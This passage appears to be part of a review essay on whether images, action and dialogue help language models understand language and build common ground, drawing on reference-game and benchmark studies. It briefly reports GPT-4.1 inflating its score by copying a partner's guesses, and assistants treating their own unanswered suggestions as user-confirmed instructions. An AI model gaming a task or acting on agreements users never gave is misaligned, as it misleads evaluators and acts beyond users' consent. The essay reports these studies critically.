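Takmaz, Bylinina and Dotlačil (2025) describe a typical entry in *Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models*. They used BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. Their text-only model scored 74.8% and their multimodal model 73.8%, which was still better than the organisers' multimodal models. The multimodal model did better than the text-only one at keeping track of objects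 in a story and on a test of world knowledge. However, it had also been trained on 50 million words of captions that the text-only model had not, and Takmaz and colleagues think the captions themselves may have helped, since many were spoken descriptions of a whole scene.

In *Loop Before You Leap*, Hotta, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) trained the missing third model, which read the same captions as the multimodal models but without the images. Each model had a budget of 100 million words of unique text, and captions made up half of that budget for the multimodal models. Each score is an average over three training runs.

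| Training data | BLiMP score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 76.2 |
| Half ordinary text, half captions, no images | 70.5 |
| The same text and captions, with images | 72.3 |

Replacing ordinary text with captions lowered the model's grammar score by 5.71 points, as the middle row shows, and adding the images raised it by 1.85. Comparing only the first and last rows gives a net loss of about four points, which could be wrongly blamed on the images. The 5.71-point drop includes the effects of other changes besides the smaller number of ordinary sentences. To make room for the captions, the researchers kept only the first half of the text collection, which happened to leave out film subtitles and Simple Wikipedia and to double the share of speech to and by children. The short captions also changed how the training program grouped its examples.

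The gain from images was 2.23, 0.28 and 3.04 points in the three runs, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.67 to 5.37, so the true effect could be zero. The models did use the pictures, because when Hotta and colleagues swapped the images around, the models got worse at predicting at least 98.6% of the captions. But the models received each image as a single vector, which doesn't show what part of the scene each word describes. The researchers suspect that pictures help with grammar only if a learner can match parts of a sentence to the things and events it describes.

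Grammar may be the wrong place to look for a benefit from images, since seeing a mug doesn't tell anyone that "the mugs is" is wrong. Bylinina looked instead for improvement in knowledge of what things are like, using pictures without captions. Her inspiration was Augustine's account of learning words as a child, when his elders pointed at things and named them. She ran 563,000 labelled image regions through a vision model trained without any text. For each word, she averaged the outputs for all the regions it labelled, and used this average as the word's starting vector instead of random numbers. She then trained the language model as usual on about 10 million words of text.

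Visual starting vectors did not consistently change grammar scores. But on a test of whether a model knows the properties of things, all nine versions with these vectors scored higher than their text-only counterparts, by 1.3 percentage points on average. On an adapted test, a model should assign a higher probability to "A cucumber is green" than to "A dune is green". The visual starting vectors added 2.2 to 2.9 points in three pairs of runs, and helped most with colour, which people blind from birth also find hardest to work out.

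Bylinina couldn't confirm that the gain came from the model knowing more about the words that had come with pictures. Words that label images tend to be common, and when she compared words of similar frequency, the ones without pictures gained just as much. The benefit may have spread from one word to another during training, especially as many of the words without pictures shared pieces with words that had them.

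Children also learn from speech long before they can read, and training with images seems to affect speech models differently from text models. *The Curious Case of Visual Grounding* (Sauter, Zuidema and de Heer Kloots, 2025) examined how closely models group related words, such as "piano" with "violin" or "justice" with "fairness". Training with images made these groups tighter in a text model, even for abstract words, but looser in a model that learned from sound recordings. Sauter and colleagues conclude that current methods sharpen meaning only where a model already represents it clearly. They compared only one pair of models of each kind, but the result counts against the idea that pictures first lead a model to represent meaning.

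### Elbows, hips and the number 3

The tests so far measure general language skills or simple facts. In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions that people should be able to answer by imagining what they would see, hear or feel. For example, are your elbows higher or lower than your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back? The questions contain no pictures, so models with and without vision can take the same test. In four cases, the researchers could compare a text-only model with a vision model built from it.

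| Text-only model | Score | Same model with vision added | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 38.3% | 41.6% | 3.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.0% | 45.6% | 2.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 49.4% | 51.0% | 1.6 |
| Qwen2-72B | 62.3% | 63.9% | 1.6 |

The average gain was 2.3 points, which Yang and colleagues call no clear advantage, although all four differences were gains. On the questions about sight alone, the average gain was 2.7 points. Adding vision also involved further training on text, so these small gains may not have come from the images. The difference between the small and large Qwen2 models was about eight times the gain from adding vision to either.

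People scored 86%, while the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69%. The whole gap came from questions about sight. On questions about sound, touch, taste and smell, the model scored 91.6%, while the students who provided the human score got 88%. The model evidently didn't need a sense of taste to know that corn is less bitter than coffee, which people have often written about.

The visual questions were harder partly because many of them required imagining a change to a shape. One was which way the lower half of a 3 opens if the number is cut in half horizontally. The correct answer is left, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered "up". Training on images gave models no obvious advantage on these questions, since the text-only model Qwen-Max had the highest score, 61%. Further training on questions from the test, without pictures, raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 58% to 79%. Some of this gain may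 have come from practice with the format, but it was far larger than the gain from adding vision in any of the pairs.

These models are several generations old, and today's would probably score higher. The comparison also concerns models that were trained on text first and had vision added later, so LeCun could say that it shows only the weakness of that method. The Tencent and Meta models, which were trained on pictures and text together from the start, also showed little general benefit to language, which partly answers this objection.

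### Counting mugs

Pictures can ground a model's words only if the model sees well. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy, some with pictures. One question shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from several companies got it wrong.

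The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers had written the questions in families of four close variants, and when a model had to be consistently right across a family, the average for the same five fell to 85.8%. Most of this drop is what one would expect from occasional, unrelated slips. A model that is right 97% of the time will get four questions in a row right about 89% of the time:

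0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 0.89

Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers across the 18 models, so when a model failed at something easy, it had usually not seen it properly. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these questions than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a collection of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses in current models.

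The best models clearly connect the word "steam" with the look of steam, or they would do much worse. The connection is less reliable than a person's, and extra reasoning doesn't help much when a model has misread the scene. This may also explain why training on pictures has added so little to language understanding. A model that sometimes miscounts mugs in a photograph can't rely on the photograph to correct what it has read about mugs. That is only a guess, since neither test compared models trained with and without images.

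### Acting in simulated worlds

Looking at pictures is very different from moving a mug and seeing what happens. Researchers have been connecting language to action in simulated worlds for more than fifty years. Around 1970, Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU, a program that took typed instructions and moved coloured blocks on a simulated table. If a user told it to grasp "the pyramid" when there were several, it could reply that it didn't know which one they meant. Like "The blue one?", this reply was a request for clarification, but SHRDLU had not learned to make it. Winograd had written the program's rules and nearly all its vocabulary by hand, and they worked only for blocks.

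Later programs learned the words for themselves. In *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (2017), Hermann, Hill and colleagues put an agent in simulated rooms and gave it written instructions to find particular objects. The agent started with almost no knowledge of language and was rewarded for reaching the right object. By trial and error, it learned words for shapes, colours and positions, and could then follow new combinations of them. It also learned new words faster as its vocabulary grew. For *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), Abramson and colleagues recorded pairs of people in a simulated playroom, where one gave the other instructions or asked questions, and trained agents to imitate them.

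These agents show that a machine can learn what some words mean by acting on them, which is what Harnad asked for. But they had far less language than a model trained on text, and none could have discussed a subject such as tax law, so we can't tell from them whether acting improves language understanding in general.

To test that, researchers would have to give experience of acting to a model that already has broad language skills. Xiang and colleagues (2023) came close in *Language Models Meet World Models*. They sent an agent around a simulated household, sometimes with a goal and sometimes at random, and further trained existing language models on records of what it did. The models got better at planning household tasks and keeping track of where things were. But they received the records as text, and might have learned as much from a person's written notes. The experiment shows that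 ordinary writing leaves out useful facts about where things end up in a house, and that a simulator can supply them.

Tong and colleagues included action in a different form. Some of their data were recorded journeys, in which the model saw a view, read a description of a movement and had to predict the next view. It learned to do this well mainly from ordinary video and needed few recorded journeys. A model trained on the full mixture, including the journeys, predicted text slightly worse than one trained on text alone, but the mixture also contained captions, so the effect of the journeys on language is unknown. The model also learned from movements that someone else had made, so it never chose where to go and never found out that it had been wrong about what would happen.

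A direct test of the kind that van Duijn and colleagues found missing would need two copies of the same language model. One would act in a simulated house, choosing what to pick up and whom to ask. The other would receive a recording of everything the first saw, did and heard, but would make no choices. Both would have the same words and pictures, so if the first copy then understood new conversations better, the difference would have come from acting in the house.

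## Whether systems that can see build common ground in conversation

If earlier systems conversed badly because they couldn't see what their partner saw, models that can see should do about as well as people. Researchers can test this simpler idea without putting a model in a simulated house. They can give a multimodal model and its partner the same pictures, let them talk, and see whether they settle on shared names, as the Stanford students did with their tangram figures.

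### Twelve baskets

*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest test. LVLMs are large vision-language models, which handle both pictures and text. The test used photographs of 12 baskets, because individual baskets have no ready-made names. One partner, the director, saw the baskets in a particular order. The other, the matcher, had the same 12 photographs plus four extras, and had to put the right ones in the director's order. The partners typed to each other as much as they liked over four rounds, with a new order each time. A person or OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could take either role, which gave four kinds of pair. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 access to everything both partners had written and instructed it to be concise.

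| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Average change per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | 80% | +4.0 points |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% | −5.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | 85% | −15.3 points |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | lowest of the four | −1.1 points (not significant) |

The human pairs behaved much like the students in the tangram experiment. They finished above 90% accuracy, and on average they used about 75 fewer words each round. One pair came to call a basket the "scary rodent". Two copies of GPT-5.2 started with about three times as many words as two people, never shortened their messages, and finished at 77%. Where a human matcher would type "got it", GPT-5.2 typically repeated the whole description.

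Accuracy fell fastest, by 15 points a round, when GPT-5.2 directed a person. At that rate, a pair that started at 85% would be near 40% by the fourth round. GPT-5.2 kept using new words for baskets it had already described, and some people who asked it clarifying questions seemed to give up. When asked whether the collaboration had improved over time, these people gave an average rating of 2.1 out of 5.

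The accuracy scores don't support a conclusion as strong as Zeng and colleagues' claim that GPT-5.2 showed "no hint of any ability to build common ground". After the first round, GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, so a matcher who understood it perfectly would still have put them in the wrong places. Those errors reflect a failure to keep track of a list and are poor evidence about whether the partners understood each other.

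The researchers had also switched off GPT-5.2's reasoning, the step-by-step working a model can produce before it answers, so that people wouldn't have to wait for replies. They later switched it on for a few games between two copies of the model.

| Reasoning setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (main experiment) | 92% | 90% | 84% | 77% |
| Low | 100% | 92% | 100% | 92% |
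| Medium | 92% | 92% | 100% | 92% |
| High | 92% | 92% | 83% | 100% |

Zeng and colleagues see no sign of common ground here because accuracy didn't rise steadily, but a pair that starts at 92% has misplaced one basket and has almost no room to improve. Each setting had at most two games, so the individual figures mean little, but all three settings ended at least as high as the human pairs' "over 90%". The decline therefore seems to have come from running the model without reasoning. That didn't cause the long, repetitive descriptions, which continued in the follow-up games. GPT-5.2 had done worst with a human partner, but nobody tested that pairing with reasoning turned on.

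Pairs of different models did badly. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 placed 8% of the baskets correctly in the last round, and 62.5% when they swapped roles. Each arrangement was also tested in only one or two games, but the results fit a pattern from a larger experiment.

### Names that only one kind of partner can use

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had partners take turns describing one of ten tangram figures. Over 50 turns, each figure came up five times. On each turn, the other partner picked a figure without asking questions, and then both partners learned which one had been described. The AI player was GPT-5, with a little reasoning.

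| | Two people | Two copies of GPT-5 | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, start to end | 81% to 93% | 56% to 99% | 54% to 70% |
| Words per description, start to end | 20 to 6 | 58 to 56 | about 30 at the end |
| Overlap with the last description of the same figure, at the end | 0.43 | about twice the human figure | 0.30 |

The two copies of GPT-5 started at 56% and improved by playing, so they didn't fully understand each other at first. Their improvement looks like common ground by any ordinary standard. GPT-5 reasoned before answering, swapped roles with its partner and was told the right answer after every turn. Any of these might explain why the GPT-5 pairs improved while the pairs in the basket game got worse.

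Mixed pairs also improved, but they still failed on nearly a third of turns at the end. In human pairs, 68% of descriptions of the figures were comparisons, such as "the ice skater", and 12% were purely geometric. In GPT-5 pairs, only 5% were comparisons, and most of the rest mixed comparison with geometry. Both human and GPT-5 directors generally stuck more closely to their wording after it had worked, but GPT-5 didn't reliably do so when its partner was a person.

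Jones and colleagues then tried to remove the difference in style. They told GPT-5 to use comparisons, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. It followed these instructions well enough that 59% of its partners took it for a person, compared with 12% under the ordinary instructions. Mixed pairs became somewhat more accurate, and their messages were as short as those between people. But mixed pairs still made more mistakes than human pairs and reused fewer words. Two copies of GPT-5 with the same instructions were concise and highly accurate.

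So wordiness wasn't the main problem. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners also need to interpret the figures in similar ways. Two people looking at a tangram are likely to identify the same dancer, and two copies of a model the same arrangement of triangles. But a person and a model can receive the same image and interpret it differently, much like the person and the robot at the table of objects.

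### Success without pacts

Two partners may use the same words because they have agreed on them or just because they describe things alike. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the difference. The study compared 42 human pairs from an existing collection of spoken games with 45 pairs of GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting. One partner described a highlighted piece on a board of 20 tangrams, and the other had to find it. The human pairs succeeded in 99.8% of rounds and the GPT-5 pairs in 95%.

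The researchers then created artificial pairs by matching one real pair's conversation about a piece with another real pair's conversation about the same piece, at a similar stage of the game. Both members of an artificial pair had experience of the piece, but they had never talked to each other. If shared words come from a shared history, real pairs should share many more words than artificial ones.

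Human partners developed shared wording by talking to each other. It appeared in about one in five turns in real pairs and in hardly any turns in artificial pairs, whose members had not spoken to each other. For GPT-5, the figures were 97.9% in real pairs and 98.2% in artificial ones, so two copies of the model shared wording about equally often whether or not they had spoken.

GPT-5's turns averaged about 59 tokens and people's about 7, which weakens the comparison. Almost any two descriptions as long as GPT-5's will share something, and a measure already at 98% can't rise much even if the partners do adapt to each other. A different measure, the amount of shared wording in each round, did show a small gap between real and artificial GPT-5 pairs. The games also ended whenever GPT-5 gave away a piece's label, so its pairs mentioned each piece only 1.7 times on average, against 3.9 for people,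 and had less chance to shorten their descriptions. Still, people had already shortened theirs by the second mention, while GPT-5 barely had.

History does make a difference to GPT-5, since its pairs in the other tangram game went from 56% to 99% by playing. But the result shows that repeated words are weak evidence that two partners have formed a conceptual pact. GPT-5 mostly didn't need one, because its first descriptions were detailed enough to work for almost any copy of itself. Extra words put almost no burden on a model, but a human partner has to spend effort reading them.

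Even success at a task can be misleading evidence of common ground. *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground* (Imai, İnan and colleagues, 2025) compared three models, all now old, with people in a game where each partner has three photographs and the two must work out which ones they both have. Each model played 50 games with itself.

| Players | Score (of 18) | Words per game | Turns per game |
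|---|---|---|---|
| People | 16.6 | 338 | 74 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 800 | 15 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.5 | 428 | 23 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 12.6 | 806 | 15 |

Some of the points that make GPT-4.1 look close to human came from copying. In 56 of the 150 rounds, both partners had the same correct answers, so a player could do well by copying the other's guesses. GPT-4.1 scored 1.1 points higher, out of six, in those rounds than in the others, while people scored less than 0.1 higher. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 not to reveal its guesses, its advantage in those rounds dropped to 0.26 points.

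Imai and colleagues also measured how closely each description matched its photograph. Closer matches didn't go with better scores, and people, who scored highest, had the loosest matches. Once two people have agreed to call a photograph "the kite one", they can leave out nearly everything else in it. A model that describes each photograph in full every time sees well enough but doesn't use what its partner knows.

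### What both can see and what both have agreed

Two people can see the same objects without having agreed which one they are talking about. In *Seeing Is Not Sharing*, Li, Gatt and Poesio (2026) tested whether models make this distinction. They used 128 recorded conversations in which one person guides another along a route and their maps differ slightly. In one case, the guide's map has two parked vans and the follower's has one. When the guide mentions "the parked van", meaning the upper one, the follower thinks of the lower one, and the conversation may continue as if they had understood each other.

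What the human speakers meant and how their partners understood them had already been recorded for 13,077 such expressions. The models read the conversation as overhearers and had to say whether both people currently had the same landmark in mind. Li and colleagues mostly tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a small multimodal model, and varied the information it had about the maps. The overall score runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to "same" and "not the same" cases.

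| Information about the maps | Overall score | "Same" cases it got right | "Not the same" cases it got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.591 | 59% | 68% |
| Names of the landmarks on each map | 0.636 | 76% | 53% |
| Written description of the differences | 0.668 | 81% | 53% |
| Images of both maps | 0.671 | 82% | 52% |
| Blank images | 0.407 | 22% | 91% |
| Images of unrelated maps | 0.402 | 22% | 88% |

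The images raised the score by 0.080 and the written description raised it by 0.077, so nearly all of the benefit came from information that fits in a few lines of text. This is good evidence for the weaker version of the shared-scene claim, that a system needs to know what is in front of its partner but may not need to see it. The text wasn't a perfect substitute for the images, though, because it left out most of the layout and listed differences that someone had already found by looking at both maps. A model given the images would have to find those differences itself.

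Information about the maps also made the model worse at detecting when two people had not yet agreed. It caught 68% of those cases without the information and 52% with it. Li and colleagues argue that the model treated a landmark on both maps as one that both people already had in mind. A landmark's presence on both maps doesn't by itself establish physical co-presence, because it doesn't show either person what the other is attending to. The model made the same mistake with the written descriptions, so the problem isn't specific to images.

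With the map images, the model was right 73.7% of the time overall. This is only slightly better than a program that always answered "same" would have done, since the two people agreed in 72.1% of cases. The bias also varied between models. The other four were all of similar size or smaller. Two of them answered "same" more often when given the maps, starting from a lower rate than the first model or reaching a similar one. A third answered "same" less often with the maps, and the fourth rarely did so with or without them. Li and colleagues found that models in the fourth one's family were worse at reading the maps. None of the five was a leading model.

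### Seeing well and asking well

Most of these games test two abilities at once. A matcher who picks the wrong basket may have misjudged which one fits the description, or may have failed to ask for a detail that would have settled it. Wang and Rambow (2026), in *When Seeing Is Not Enough*, tested the two separately, using newer models than the other reference games had. They gave eight models, playing the matcher, descriptions from successful human games with dogs, baskets and tangrams. GPT-5.4 played the director and answered questions.

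The matcher got one of four starting points: a full description with no questions allowed, a full description with questions allowed, a single vague detail with questions allowed, or no information. In the last case, it had to find the item by asking questions that the director could answer only with "yes", "no" or "unclear". These are the percentages of items that five of the models matched correctly.

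| Matcher | Full description, no questions | Full description, questions allowed | One vague detail, questions allowed | Yes-or-no questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.5 | 89.9 | 89.0 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8 | 69.5 | 71.4 | 59.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.1 | 69.4 | 65.5 | 43.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 47.9 | 49.0 | 37.1 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 33.6 | 35.0 | 35.3 | 21.6 |

GPT-5.5 got a third of the items wrong even when given a description that had worked between people. Much of its trouble was therefore in matching words to pictures. Gemini 3.1 Pro was much better at this. At its best it was about 7 points behind people overall, and it matched them on one set of baskets. Better vision evidently closes much of the gap. Bingham (2026), in *TRACE*, found a similar weakness in older image models, which picked the right tangram from a single human description 15% to 39% of the time,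 compared with roughly 77% to 80% for people.

But Gemini lost its lead when it had to find things out by asking. It asked more questions than GPT-5.5 and got slightly fewer items right. We can't tell how far either model was from human performance, because no people played with yes-or-no questions alone. Still, the comparison between the models shows that being good at matching a description to a picture doesn't guarantee being good at getting a description from a partner.

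Reasoning also helped GPT-5.4 on the tangrams. A medium amount raised its score from 52.4% to 60.7% when it could ask questions, but only from 50.6% to 52.4% when it couldn't. A high setting added almost nothing further. Reasoning seems to have helped the model use a conversation more than it helped the model see.

The models revised an earlier choice in fewer than 2% of cases. Of these 49 revisions, 26 replaced a wrong answer with the right one. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in 13 of its 17 revisions, while none of GPT-5.4's six corrected an error. Most of these models therefore did poorly by Benotti and Blackburn's test of repair.

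Wang and Rambow also found that models generally did better with descriptions written by GPT-5.4 than with descriptions written by people. Similarly, in the tangram game, GPT-5 coordinated well only with copies of itself. A developer who tests a dialogue system by pairing it with copies of itself will therefore tend to overestimate how well it will communicate with customers.

Developers have released stronger models since these tests. The gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the other models suggests that the matching scores will soon be outdated. This is less clear for the scores on asking, since the model with the best vision had no advantage there.

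### Taking agreement for granted in text

Similar failures occur in ordinary text chat, where there is usually nothing to look at, so a lack of shared sight may not be their cause. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023), Omar Shaikh and colleagues had already studied conversations in which one person acts as an expert listener, checking whether a language model in that person's place would produce the same grounding acts, such as clarifying questions. The models produced far fewer and tended to carry on as if they and their partner already understood each other. In 2025, Shaikh and another group examined logs of real chats. According to Zeng and colleagues' summary of that work, the models started grounding acts much less often than people did, and early failures to do so predicted trouble later in the conversation.

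An obvious remedy is to make models ask more questions, as many assistants now do. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects users. They gave 180 people three everyday decisions to make with an assistant, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions, such as whether they would rather fit the lock themselves. Everyone then got one answer per decision. Two of the three answers broke a requirement the person had been given, for example by recommending a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

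| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions felt better understood, were more satisfied and checked less. They were also more likely to accept a faulty answer if the assistant had asked about the faulty part (60%) than if it had not (43%). One explanation is that people took the question as stronger evidence of understanding than it was. Someone who has just told the assistant that they will fit the lock themselves may assume it also has the delivery date right. People had misread the robot's "Got it" in the same way.

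Zheng and colleagues can't rule out the simpler explanation that people accepted these parts because the parts matched preferences they had just stated. The parts nobody had asked about followed a preference picked at random. The researchers also fixed the number of faulty answers in advance. In real use, an assistant that asks questions might make fewer mistakes, so it could help overall even if people catch fewer of those that remain.

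Assistants can also mishandle agreements after the conversation is over. Many now keep a long-term memory of what users have told them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, wrote pairs of histories that differ only in how the user responds when the assistant offers to turn down all future sales pitches. In one the user agrees, and in the other the user moves on without answering. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should turn it down in the first case and ask the user in the second.

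Even when given the entire conversation, four smaller models got both halves of a pair right only 3% to 14% of the time, and no memory system raised that above 23%. Two complete assistants, Hermes and OpenJarvis, showed one way this failure happens. They stored 86% to 100% of the unanswered proposals they kept in memory as confirmed information or facts about the user, and so, in effect, later treated their own suggestions as instructions.

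Chen and colleagues side with Clark and Schaefer, against Stalnaker, in holding that silence should not count as agreement. In real chats, it is often unclear whether a user has agreed. In a large collection of conversations with ChatGPT, they found that users ignored 24% of the assistant's proposals and accepted another 41% only implicitly. If an assistant can send messages and spend money, it is safer for it to ask whether the user agrees.

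Chen and colleagues' fix was to add a written record of who had proposed what, whether the user had accepted it and when it applied, and to make the assistant check this record before doing anything important. With the full conversation available, DeepSeek's model got both halves right 56% of the time instead of 6%, and Qwen's 49% instead of 13%. The fix had nothing to do with perception, since the models could already read every word of the original exchange. They did much better once the record marked which parts of it both sides had agreed to.

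### What training changes

Shorter shared names don't come from sight alone, but models can learn to use them. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained a multimodal model by having it play reference games with another model. Both saw the same four pictures, and each picture came up five times. At every turn, the speaking model produced four descriptions of the target, and the listening model guessed from each one. The training then favoured the shortest description that had worked:

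best description = the one with the fewest words among those that led to the right picture

Suppose the target is a photograph of a woman with a kite, and there are other beach scenes on the table.

| Description | Words | Listener's guess |
|---|---|---|
| a woman flying a red kite on a crowded beach | 10 | right |
| woman with red kite | 4 | right |
| kite on a beach with people | 6 | wrong |
| the beach | 2 | wrong |

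The training makes "woman with red kite" more likely than the first description, which is longer, and the other two, which failed. This rule doesn't refer to earlier rounds or require the model to reuse a name. But once the partners have used a phrase successfully, trimming it often gives the shortest description that works, so the training encourages the model to build on what it said before.

The model then played with people. Over a game with photographs, its messages became 41% shorter and its partners' success rose by 16%. With tangrams, its messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. By the fourth time a picture came up, people were responding 52% faster to the photograph descriptions and 35% faster to the tangram ones. A model trained only for success wrote messages that grew 7% longer over the game. A model trained only for brevity wrote short messages, but a simulated listener's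 accuracy with them was close to chance. Vaduguru and colleagues had used no recordings of people playing repeated games, so the model learned to shorten its messages without copying people who did so.

This gives some support to the participation claim, since the model changed through practice with a partner and a reason to save words. The partner was another model, though, and the model could already process pictures before the training began. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025), by Yilun Hua, Evan Wang and Yoav Artzi, suggests that neither sight nor a live partner is essential. It used reference games made entirely of text, and none of the ordinary models tested became more efficient. After extra training, models shortened their messages, by up to 26% according to Zeng and colleagues, while their accuracy rose over the game to nearly that of the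 original models.

The training data came from television scripts, in which characters mention the same thing repeatedly. The models therefore learned to form shared names as overhearers of other people's conversations. For this one skill, Benotti and Blackburn seem to have been too pessimistic about learning from successful dialogue. But they were right that the skill doesn't emerge automatically. Ordinary language models are trained on plenty of dialogue, and Hua and colleagues still had to select the relevant passages and train on them specifically.

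Feedback on which descriptions succeed can also help a model that sees a scene from a different position than its partner. In 2024 Tang and colleagues collected nearly 3,000 descriptions that people wrote for partners who saw the same scene from another position. Models were worse than people at both writing and understanding such descriptions. According to Zeng and colleagues' summary, training a model on evidence of which descriptions had worked improved it, though it still fell short of people.

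All of this training rewards a speaker for being understood the first time. In the games that Vaduguru and colleagues' model played with people, the listener read a description and clicked on a picture, but could not ask a clarifying question such as "The blue one?" If the guess was wrong, the pair moved on to the next picture without having to clear up the misunderstanding.
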